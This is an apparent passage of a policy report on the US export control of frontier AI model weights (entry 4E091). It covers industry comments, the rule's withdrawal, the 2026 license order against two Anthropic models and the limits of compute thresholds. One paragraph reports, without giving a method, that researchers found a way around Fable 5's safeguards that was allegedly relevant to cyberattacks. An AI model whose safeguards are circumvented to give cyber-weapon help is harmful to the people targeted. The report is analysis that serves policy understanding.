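The companies did not say why they were silent about weights, but the reasons are easy to infer. Chip makers had no frontier models to export. American cloud companies could move controlled weights between their own data centers under the license exception, and they needed no license to sell access through an API. Few models, if any, had reached the compute threshold. A chip limit, by contrast, would have affected orders already under negotiation.

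### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the few companies likely to hold weights that 4E091 covered. Both supported some form of export control, but neither discussed 4E091 in detail.

OpenAI set out its position in a submission to the White House on 13 March, signed by its vice president for global affairs, Christopher Lehane (2025). It proposed keeping the three tiers but moving many more countries into the first, and ending national limits on computing power. Tier 2 would contain only countries with a record of letting controlled technology leak to Tier 3.

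The only sentence on weights controls in OpenAI's submission began "Controls on model weights—if any—should strike a balance". The balance was between protecting American intellectual property and getting customers to use American models instead of Chinese ones. Elsewhere in the submission, OpenAI warned that weights could be stolen even in friendly countries and suggested requiring data centers there to protect them. OpenAI was therefore open to the security conditions in the license exception for weights but doubtful about the license requirement that made those conditions binding.

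OpenAI's proposal may have been stricter than the rule on API access, which BIS had not prohibited. The proposal described Tier 3 countries as prohibited from "accessing democratic AI systems", which, read literally, would include access through an API.

Anthropic "strongly" supported the rule. In its comment of 29 April, it asked the government to keep the May compliance date even if it planned to change the rule, arguing that a delay would give Chinese companies time to stockpile chips. Anthropic also recommended "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights", but did not say which weights or what restrictions. Its detailed requests were about chips and enforcement. It proposed lowering the 1,700-chip limit for sales without a license, letting Tier 2 countries earn larger allocations through agreements with the United States, and giving BIS more money. Fortune (2025) had noted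 in March that Anthropic wanted tighter chip limits for Tier 2, while most of the industry wanted looser ones.

Anthropic supplied test results, a kind of evidence that BIS had left out of the rule. In the tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better advice than earlier models on key steps toward a biological weapon and made fewer mistakes on critical tasks. It still made several critical errors, and Anthropic judged that it could provide only limited help. The results support BIS's general worry about how models were developing, but they do little to justify a threshold of 10^26 training operations, because Anthropic did not relate the model's performance to how many operations it took to train.

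### Governments and Congress

On 13 January two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, issued a joint statement expressing concern about restrictions on access to chips for some member states and their companies. They argued that selling advanced chips to the whole European Union was in America's own interest.

Among the 17 member states outside the partner group, Poland had a particular grievance because, by Glueck's account, the leaked draft had listed Poland and Switzerland among 20 favored countries. In February Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced a $700 million data center expansion in Warsaw with Prime Minister Donald Tusk. Microsoft then reported that leaders of partners like Poland were asking why they had been relegated to Tier 2.

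The same list governed weights, and it would have had odd effects inside the European Union. A German company could have stored controlled weights on its own server in Warsaw, subject to the security conditions, while a Polish company would have faced a presumption of denial both in Warsaw and at its branch in Berlin. The European complaints did not mention this, perhaps because most of the closed models were American and European customers could still use them through an API.

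China's commerce ministry also responded on 13 January, accusing the United States of abusing export controls and interfering in other countries' trade with China. It mentioned model parameters as well as chips. China lost little from 4E091 directly, since American developers were not giving their best weights to Chinese companies. The objection about other countries' trade was more substantial, because the rule was meant to get the rest of the world to help keep both chips and weights out of China.

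Congress was divided. On 2 January the House China Select Committee (2025) wrote to the Commerce Department about the coming controls on chips and closed-weight models, arguing that China's use of foreign subsidiaries and overseas cloud services called for a "global answer". In April seven Republican senators asked for the rule's withdrawal, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. By then, critics included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Senate Republicans and European Union officials, as Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported.

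### The public docket

The Federal Register's record for the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) rule lists 67 comments received by mid-May. Five commenters also published their comments themselves. These five show a range of views on weights, but they are too few to indicate how many of the 67 addressed 4E091. The Semiconductor Industry Association did not discuss weights, Anthropic mentioned them in one clause, and three research organizations discussed models at greater length.

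The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, supported the rule's general approach in MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). It asked BIS to change how it defined controlled models in relation to open-weight ones, which was also the part of 4E091 that lawyers found hardest to interpret. MIRI also raised algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that produce the same capability with less computation. Suppose such progress halves the operations needed every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations in 2025 would then have an equal in 2027 that takes

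10^26 ÷ 2^2 = 2.5 × 10^25

operations, well below the compute threshold. BIS could have lowered the threshold in response, but it would then have controlled more models with each revision, including many that foreign developers could match.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, focused on theft. Its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* recommended securing important models stored abroad, because stolen weights would give an adversary a "compute shortcut". BIS had meant 4E091 to close that gap in the chip controls.

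The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued for spreading American models as widely as possible. In its comment, it described diffusion as valuable because developers learn how to improve their models from how people around the world use them. This is a better argument for letting foreigners use American models than for sending them the weights, because a developer can study requests that arrive through its API, but a customer who runs the weights on its own servers doesn't have to share any usage data.

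MIRI filed its comment on 14 May and presented it as advice on export controls in general. The Bureau of Industry and Security had announced the rule's withdrawal the day before, in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).

### Would 4E091 have burdened American companies?

Just Security reported that Google warned export rules could place "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". The burden of the control on weights would have depended on how a company served its foreign customers.

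A company that ran its models only from American data centers would not have had to do anything to comply. But Microsoft pointed out that customers want fast responses, which requires storing model weights on servers near them. The license exception would have allowed this, so the main burden would have been meeting the security conditions.

Oracle's complaints about data center security also apply here. Glueck objected that no foreign data center could comply with the conditions, because FedRAMP High, the cloud standard behind them, confines data to places under US jurisdiction. BIS can't have meant to include that requirement in a rule about storing weights abroad, and it had asked only for protection consistent with FedRAMP High, but it would have been wise to state in the rule that the requirement didn't apply.

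The deadline was a more practical problem. OpenAI said FedRAMP approval usually took 12 to 18 months, while BIS gave companies 12 months from publication. Getting the outside assessor's certificate that BIS wanted might have been quicker than getting government approval, but many companies would have needed the same few assessors.

The hardest cases would have been customers who want a cloud company's equipment on their own premises. Glueck asked what would happen to banks that do this, and to "sovereign clouds", which keep a country's data under local control. He was asking about chips, but the questions are harder for weights. If an Indian bank housed an American company's locked servers, the bank's building would have had to meet the security conditions, even if the weights counted as sent only to the American company. An API would have been a tolerable substitute for most customers, but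 not for those whose regulators forbid sending data to someone else's data center.

### Would it have pushed other countries toward Chinese or open models?

The argument that customers would switch to Chinese alternatives was weak against the chip limits in the short run, because Huawei could not make enough good chips. It was much stronger against the weights control, because anyone could download DeepSeek's R1. Glueck predicted in February that customers would turn to Chinese cloud companies offering models like DeepSeek's.

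But 4E091 took little away from those customers, who had seldom been offered closed weights and could still use the models through an API. A customer who insisted on holding the weights would probably have chosen an open model anyway. The control might have mattered more later if American developers had wanted to license their closed weights to foreign companies.

Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), described an incentive for Tier 2 developers to publish the weights of advanced models trained on US-controlled chips, because unpublished weights would be subject to US export law. Tier 2 countries might therefore favor open models, and China could present itself as the patron of open development while the United States built "a walled garden".

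Harithas's argument needs a qualification, because the control applied only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Steptoe estimated that training a model of that size cost about $70 million in computing, and few developers in Tier 2 were ready to spend that much in early 2025. But the chip limits would not have kept them below the threshold for long, because a validated Tier 2 company could have held the equivalent of 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025, enough to reach 10^26 operations in about a month of training. The company could then have published its model, asked the US government for permission to sell the weights, or kept the weights in its own country and sold access to the model.

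### Was it fair to foreign developers?

Harithas thought the larger danger was political. American officials talk of "de-risking", or reducing dependence on China, and Tier 2 countries might start to apply the same logic to the United States. Harithas expected them to move away from American technology slowly rather than rebel openly. A rule that let Washington decide where a Brazilian company could send its own model would have given that company a reason to look for other chips, even if it never applied for a license.

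BIS answered that a model is equally dangerous wherever it was trained. That justifies treating French and American models alike, but not treating a French developer better than a Brazilian one with the same security, as the headquarters test did. OpenAI's proposal to let countries qualify for Tier 1 through their conduct would have addressed part of that complaint if the United States had judged their conduct evenly.

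ArentFox Schiff also warned that the red flag for cloud providers could become a "vast expansion" of export law, reaching AI training services that an American provider sold to a foreign company's American subsidiary. Providers were mainly expected to ask about the customer's plans, which is less than the warning suggests. But a provider that risked being charged with aiding a violation might have preferred to turn such customers away, and BIS did not specify how much checking would protect it.

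### The case for security conditions and delay

The security conditions were the strongest argument for the control. Companies and analysts agreed more about them than about any of the rule's lists or quotas. IAPS wanted protection for models stored abroad, MIRI thought weight security was becoming more important, and OpenAI listed weight security among possible requirements even for America's allies. Microsoft also wanted to keep the data center standards.

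BIS had also claimed that the control would delay the spread of each new generation of weights. The delay depends on security, since a single theft ends it, and on developers choosing not to publish. MIRI's comment went further and discussed a coordinated pause in dangerous AI development. An export control could support such a pause by keeping existing weights from spreading, but it would not stop anyone from training a more capable model domestically.

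Those who agreed that weights should be secured did not necessarily agree that exporting them should require a license. The government could have directly required developers to protect their weights at home and abroad, which would have covered the American data centers that 4E091 left out. But export law gave BIS power only over transfers and releases of the weights, so its security conditions depended on the license requirement, which OpenAI had questioned with the words "if any."

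## Why was the rule withdrawn, and what replaced it?

The Trump administration said it was withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule because the rule burdened American companies and offended friendly countries. Both complaints were mainly about the chip limits. The administration withdrew the control on model weights, 4E091, along with the rest of the rule, but the entry stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. During that time the government used export law against two closed models without relying on 4E091.

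### The announcement of May 2025

In late April 2025, Reuters reported that officials were considering replacing the rule's three tiers of countries with agreements between governments. On 7 May, Bloomberg reported that the administration planned to rescind the rule. A Commerce Department spokesperson called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one. By then, companies had spent four months lobbying against the chip limits.

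The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed the reports on 13 May. BIS argued in its press release that the rule would have stifled innovation, imposed burdensome requirements on companies, and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". It planned to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and to issue a replacement rule later. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime.

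BIS did not mention model weights in the release, and the reasons it gave apply poorly to them. Few companies had complained about 4E091, and most of the work of complying with it would probably have come from security conditions that were still eight months away. The diplomatic reason applies a little better, because the list of partner countries also determined whose companies could receive weights, but the European complaints had been about chips. Kessler also promised to keep American AI technology "out of the hands of our adversaries", which was the purpose of 4E091.

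BIS could have dropped the chip limits and kept the weights control, which had its own entry, license requirement and foreign direct product rule. It would only have needed to keep those and the part of the license exception that applied to weights. Most likely, weights were too small a part of the dispute for anyone to make the effort. The date also suggests officials were thinking about chip sales. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, where Nvidia announced a large sale to a Saudi company, and the rule would have limited how many chips the country could buy.

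The press release exists in two versions. The department "announced" a rescission in the version on BIS's website and "initiated" one in the other. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) and an update from Morrison Foerster gave clients the second wording, which is more accurate because a press release cannot repeal a regulation. BIS had to publish an amendment in the Federal Register to remove 4E091, and it did not do so until November 2026.

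### Guidance on training AI models

Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists three guidance documents that BIS issued on the same day. In one, BIS warned companies about using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's, and in another it described how to keep American chips from being diverted. The third, a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, came closest to the subject of 4E091.

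In that statement, BIS warned that its existing end-use rules could apply to training. A company might need a license to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew the provider would train a model for a customer based in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Americans who helped with the training might also need a license. BIS set no compute threshold and did not restrict where the finished weights could go.

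National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* argues that withdrawing the rule reopened a loophole for American cloud providers serving Chinese AI developers. It says 4E091 had restricted those services, because BIS would presume that some of them led to an unlicensed export of weights.

Withdrawing the rule gave up less than that account suggests, although the account is right about the law. The warning to cloud providers, red flag 28, applied only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Chinese companies could already rent American computing power to train ordinary commercial models below that threshold. The rule would have given providers a strong reason to refuse larger training jobs, but BIS withdrew it before any provider had to comply.

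### Eighteen months without enforcement

From 15 May 2025, the regulations required a license to send controlled weights abroad, but BIS had told its officers not to enforce the requirement. By March 2026, the security conditions of the license exception also applied on paper. If an American lab had copied a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations to its own servers in Abu Dhabi that month, and the data center had no security certificate, the lab would have broken the regulations as written, but BIS would have taken no action.

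The lab faced a small risk because a later administration could have reversed Kessler's instruction, and the government generally has five years to seek penalties for an export violation. The lab could have argued that it had relied on a public promise not to enforce the rule, and a court would probably have sympathized.

Law firms described the rule's legal status with varying care. Kirkland & Ellis told clients that a formal notice and a replacement rule were still to come. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) treated the rule as already rescinded and described a move from broad licensing to "more tailored, risk-based controls". In November 2026, Morrison Foerster wrote that it had been unclear which parts of the rule were still valid, especially those that had codified or reinforced earlier BIS guidance. That uncertainty mattered more for chips than for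 model weights, because the control on weights, 4E091, had no earlier guidance behind it.

Even specialists have misstated the entry's status. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, June 2026) says that Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, also treats the classification as unavailable because BIS had rescinded the rule in May 2025. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) correctly describes the entry as a requirement that BIS was not enforcing.

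The institutions around 4E091 changed while it remained in the regulations. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and refocused it on standards and national security testing. 4E091 still used the old name in the text that allowed companies to rely on the institute's technical opinions.

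### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to impose a license requirement on a single company immediately and without public notice. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, but never this broadly.

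Researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the two sides disagreed about how serious it was. According to Rozenshtein, former White House AI adviser David Sacks claimed that the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that a tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could find. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the controls on the company's reaction to the warning.

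The department could have started enforcing 4E091, which was still in the regulations, but that would not have stopped what worried officials, because 4E091 did not restrict API access and BIS had waived it for most foreign employees of American labs. The letter required a license in both cases, and Anthropic responded by shutting off the two models for everyone.

Two weeks later Lutnick partly reversed the order in a second letter. He exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) puts the list at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after a review of the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

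The order's legal basis was weaker than that of 4E091. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick cited. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22 of the export regulations. It lets BIS require a license when an item might reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but Lutnick used it to restrict foreigners of every nationality.

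The order also depended on treating use of a model as an export, which is doubtful according to Harvard Law Review. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a customer who sends a prompt never sees the weights, architecture or code. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. This weakens the argument the government could make that customers receive a release because distillation lets them reproduce a model from its answers.

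Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory that a dangerous answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary for, say, developing a listed cyberattack tool. That would justify restricting such answers, but it would justify cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not block the answers, which was the point in dispute.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, probably before any court could rule. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) had called the order "a significant new application" of export control powers and asked what it meant for other AI companies. Those companies had seen the government reject a published rule with a numerical threshold as burdensome, then impose a stricter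 control on one competitor overnight.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in a rule mostly about chips. According to the BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote that rule. The administration now calls AI "super intelligence" under one of Trump's executive orders.

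The repeal left no part of the weights control in place. BIS removed 4E091, the license requirement for weights, the foreign direct product rule for weights, red flag 28, the definition of model weights, and License Exception AIA, which had let eligible companies store weights abroad, according to the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave no separate reason for dropping 4E091, the control on model weights, in the summary at the head of the rule. It described the deletions as formalizing the May 2025 decision and noted that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Its press release did not mention weights. Gayed gives a reason, calling the weights control an overreach that pushed allied governments toward foreign hardware suppliers. But he offers no evidence for this, and customers looking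 for other suppliers were reacting to limits on chips.

Morrison Foerster noted that BIS kept two chip provisions from 2025, a license exception for manufacturing advanced chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. A French developer's chips may therefore still fall under US law, but training a model on them no longer by itself brings the weights under US law.

BIS replaced the worldwide license requirement for chips with the narrower country list that had applied before 2025. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list because it saw a high risk of diversion there. US-based companies are exempt in those five countries if the exporter files reports.

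The other main change restricts computing power that companies based in China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau rent from data centers abroad. An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the center will supply such companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power that BIS used in 2025. One Nvidia H100 has about 15,800, so the limit in H100s is

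12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second and the data center achieves 40 percent of that, a training run of 10^26 operations on 760 chips would take

10^26 ÷ (760 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds

or a little over ten years. The new limit therefore begins far below the computing power needed to train a model that 4E091 would have covered. It also applies when a customer rents the chips to run an existing model, though not to commercial recommender systems such as those used by online shops.

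The new rule is closer to the promised replacement than anything else BIS has issued, but it replaces only the chip half of the 2025 rule. It makes training a model harder for a rival but does nothing to stop the rival from acquiring a finished one. It also applies only to chips that someone exports or moves abroad, so it doesn't cover a Chinese company renting a data center in Texas, the kind of customer that red flag 28 concerned.

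The rule took effect at once, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise it.

### What export law still covers

The end of 4E091 did not put closed weights entirely outside export law. If no other entry on the Commerce Control List describes them, they fall into the residual class, EAR99, and seldom need a license. The table compares the two regimes for an American lab with a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations:

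| What the lab does with the weights | Under 4E091, if enforced | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies them to its own servers in London | License exception, with security conditions | No license |
| Sends them to a bank in India | License, presumption of denial | No license |
| Sends them to an ordinary private company in China | License, presumption of denial | No license, unless the lab knows of a prohibited use |
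| Sends them to a Chinese military-intelligence agency | License, presumption of denial | License |
| Sends them to a customer in Iran | License | License |
| Shows them to a Chinese employee in San Francisco | No license | No license |

The third row shows the gap that the House Foreign Affairs Committee complained about in 2024. The law would not normally prevent such a sale, though commercial self-interest makes it unlikely.

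The remaining controls depend on who receives the weights and what they will do with them. A lab needs a license to send almost anything to organizations on the Entity List, and may not knowingly support a foreign program for weapons of mass destruction. Restrictions based on use generally apply only if the lab knows, or has reason to know, about the forbidden use. BIS can remove any doubt by sending the lab an "is informed" letter, as it did to Anthropic.

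Deleting the entry also revived the question of whether weights count as technology. The government would now have to argue that they are information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown noted that the letter to Anthropic did not identify one. Still, a lab would be unwise to assume that weights are exempt. Rozenshtein considers them the "cleanest fit" for export control among the things connected with a model, and according to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology.

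Economic sanctions are a separate body of law, administered by the Treasury Department. They forbid most dealings with certain countries and people, and the sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. According to the Harvard Law Review, the government probably could not use sanctions as a general control on models, because the underlying statute does not allow the president to restrict "informational materials". It is unsettled whether a model or its answers count as such material.

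### Proposals to license models

Since the order to Anthropic, proposals in Washington have focused on who may use a model and whether its developer may release it. Mills reported in September 2026 that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler had introduced the American AI Security Act. It would require developers, even those that send nothing abroad, to let the National Security Agency test powerful models before release for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

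Two other proposals would let the government act against a dangerous model directly. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July 2026 bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither power would help much once a foreign government had its own copy of the weights, which 4E091 was meant to prevent.

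The Remote Access Security Act is closer to export control. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending in Congress at the end of June. It would give BIS explicit power over remote access to items under its jurisdiction, which could include use of a model through an API. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power when it wrote to Anthropic. The bill would not put weights on the control list, and BIS would still have to decide which models to restrict.

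BIS could list weights again without a new law. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could use classification 0Y521, a temporary category for items it wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. Unlike a letter to one company, a published entry would show every developer which technical features concerned the government. BIS could define the controlled weights by the model's test results instead of the number of operations used to train it, but it would then need a way to test models before their developers sent the weights abroad.

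The White House has so far preferred voluntary cooperation. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, Trump directed agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and said the order did not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days later, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, relying on export law instead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that month that the government should have the power to block models that outside testers found unacceptably dangerous, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) proposes building free-speech protections into any system for licensing weights, whether or not courts decide that weights are speech.

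## Would the control have worked?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced 4E091, so the evidence on whether it would have worked is indirect. That evidence bears on three questions: whether 10^26 training operations remained a good threshold for identifying the most capable models, whether a license requirement could have stopped weights from leaking, and whether rivals could have gained the same capabilities without the weights.

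### Did 10^26 operations keep marking the most capable models?

Few models were above the compute threshold of 10^26 operations in the spring of 2025, when companies were due to start complying. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates that two publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations by that April, and about 30 with more than 10^25. In a list from mid-2025, Epoch AI gave figures above the threshold for only two models, Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26.

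Most of the best models were below the control's threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, so those models took less than about 6.3 × 10^25.

Epoch AI also publishes estimates of training operations next to scores on its capabilities index:

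| Model | Release | Estimated training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

4E091 would have covered Grok 4. On a plain count of operations, it would have missed GPT-5, which scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth as many. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B came out 16 days after Grok 4 and scored almost as well with about a hundredth of Grok 4's operations. The operation counts for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, the last four scores are too close to rank with confidence, and Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. Even so, the estimate for Qwen3-235B would have to be too low by a factor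 of 20 for that model to reach the threshold.

The rule on training with another model's output might have brought GPT-5 back under control. Suppose that more than 10 percent of its training operations had used unpublished text from GPT-4o, an older closed model that Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10^25. OpenAI would then have had to add the two counts:

(6.6 × 10^25) + (3.8 × 10^25) = 1.04 × 10^26

That is just over the threshold, even without counting the operations that generated the text. Whether 4E091 covered the best model of August 2025 could therefore have depended on a detail of OpenAI's training data.

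Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's low count to a change in how developers train models. Until 2024, they typically used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for later training. Then they found ways to use reinforcement learning to produce "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods cut the pre-training needed for a given performance by a factor of ten. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training achieve the performance that had required $200 million and $2 million.

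BIS had told developers to count training done after pre-training as well, so they could not use reinforcement learning to hide operations. But for a time, an operation used for reinforcement learning increased a model's capability far more than one used for pre-training, and 4E091 counted both equally.

That advantage may not have lasted. The same article predicted that developers would soon run out of gains that took little compute, and that GPT-6 would probably take more operations to train than GPT-4.5. If so, the leading closed models of late 2026 are probably above the threshold, and 4E091 would have covered them. The index has no operation counts for closed models from early 2026 such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so outsiders can't easily confirm this.

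### An estimate for a sparse model

Open-weight models show how much capability a developer could get from a count well below 10^26, even though 4E091 would have exempted them. DeepSeek described one in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The larger version, V4-Pro, is a sparse model, which uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for any one token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters, the usual estimate gives

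6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24

or about a tenth of the threshold. Someone who counted all 1.6 trillion parameters by mistake would get 3.2 × 10^26 and conclude that the model was well over it.

The estimate leaves out training after pre-training. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. This later training would have had to use more than nine times as much computation as pre-training to bring the total to 10^26 operations, which is unlikely.

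DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro's reasoning trailed the best closed models by about three to six months. A closed model with the same design and training would have been outside 4E091, and its developer could have sent the weights to most buyers without a license.

The same calculation is less conclusive for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot's description of the model, gives 104 billion active parameters, slightly more than K2's proportions suggested. At that size, K3 would have reached the threshold after about 160 trillion training tokens, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek used. Moonshot also says that K3's design is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) ranks K3 very near the frontier at release, and second to Claude Fable 5 on one test of office work.

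### The falling cost of a given capability

The number of operations needed for a given capability also falls each year, as MIRI had pointed out in its comment on the rule. In a February 2026 article, Epoch AI offered a best guess of a tenfold fall per year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. If r is the yearly rate and t the number of years since January 2025, then

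operations needed = 10^26 ÷ r^t

By November 2026, when BIS deleted 4E091, t was about 1.83. The number of operations needed to match a model that took 10^26 in January 2025 would have been:

| Yearly fall | Operations needed in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 10 times | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| 50 times | 7.7 × 10^22 |

Even the slowest of these rates leaves the later model far below the threshold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher estimate, a 16- to 60-fold fall per year for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how one averages the data.

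The evidence behind these rates is poor. Researchers know the operation counts of few models, developers may tune their models to the benchmarks, and published estimates range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. The Epoch article acknowledges that one of its author's earlier papers may have overstated the rate by up to nine times.

Some of the gains may also depend on scale. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds for larger models, developers with the most computing power benefit most from new methods, and a high operation count remains a reasonable sign of a leading model. It is a much worse sign of whether a model is dangerous, because a model trained with fewer operations can reach the same level of capability a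 year or two later.

### Computation at the time of use

The count in 4E091 stopped when training ended, but a user can improve a model's answers after that by letting it reason for longer, or by running it many times and choosing the best result. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that performs like one trained with 10^27 when its user uses 10,000 times as much computation on each answer.

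That case is hypothetical, and many techniques for using extra computation stop helping after a point. But the paper also suggests that OpenAI's deep research tool, built on o3, may have outperformed a system pre-trained with 10^26 operations despite falling below the threshold itself.

Other rules of the time had the same weakness. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110 and the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 operations also did not count the computation used to run a model. It lists other ways to stay below such a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones. BIS had covered some of these by adding the operations used in further training to a model's existing count.

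But if a model needs many chips at the time of use to reach its best performance, its weights are worth less to a thief who has few.

### Who could check the count?

An honest developer could count its own training operations, but BIS would have found it hard to catch a dishonest or careless one. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations and another 22 that might have been, but it could not be sure because many developers published too little. Its estimates based on benchmark scores differed from known figures by an average factor of 2.2.

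The same list, for example, puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, slightly less than the later figure for GPT-5, but Epoch AI has also written that GPT-4.5 "very likely" took more operations than GPT-5. At least one of those figures must be wrong. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 could be off by a factor of 2.2, the model could have been on either side of the threshold.

BIS never finalized the quarterly reports it had proposed in 2024, and companies using License Exception AIA did not have to file anything. BIS would have needed a reason to suspect a company before demanding its records.

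### Could BIS have moved the threshold?

Defenders of the control can reply that BIS never meant the 10^26 threshold to be permanent. BIS had promised to consider better measures, and the 2018 export control act calls for rules that can adapt. But it is hard to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold.

In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the risks may be most acute at the "constantly advancing frontier", meaning the largest and most advanced models available at any time. To cover only those models, it would have had to raise the threshold as training runs grew. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. Epoch AI concluded more generally that a regulator must either cope with a growing number of models or keep raising its threshold.

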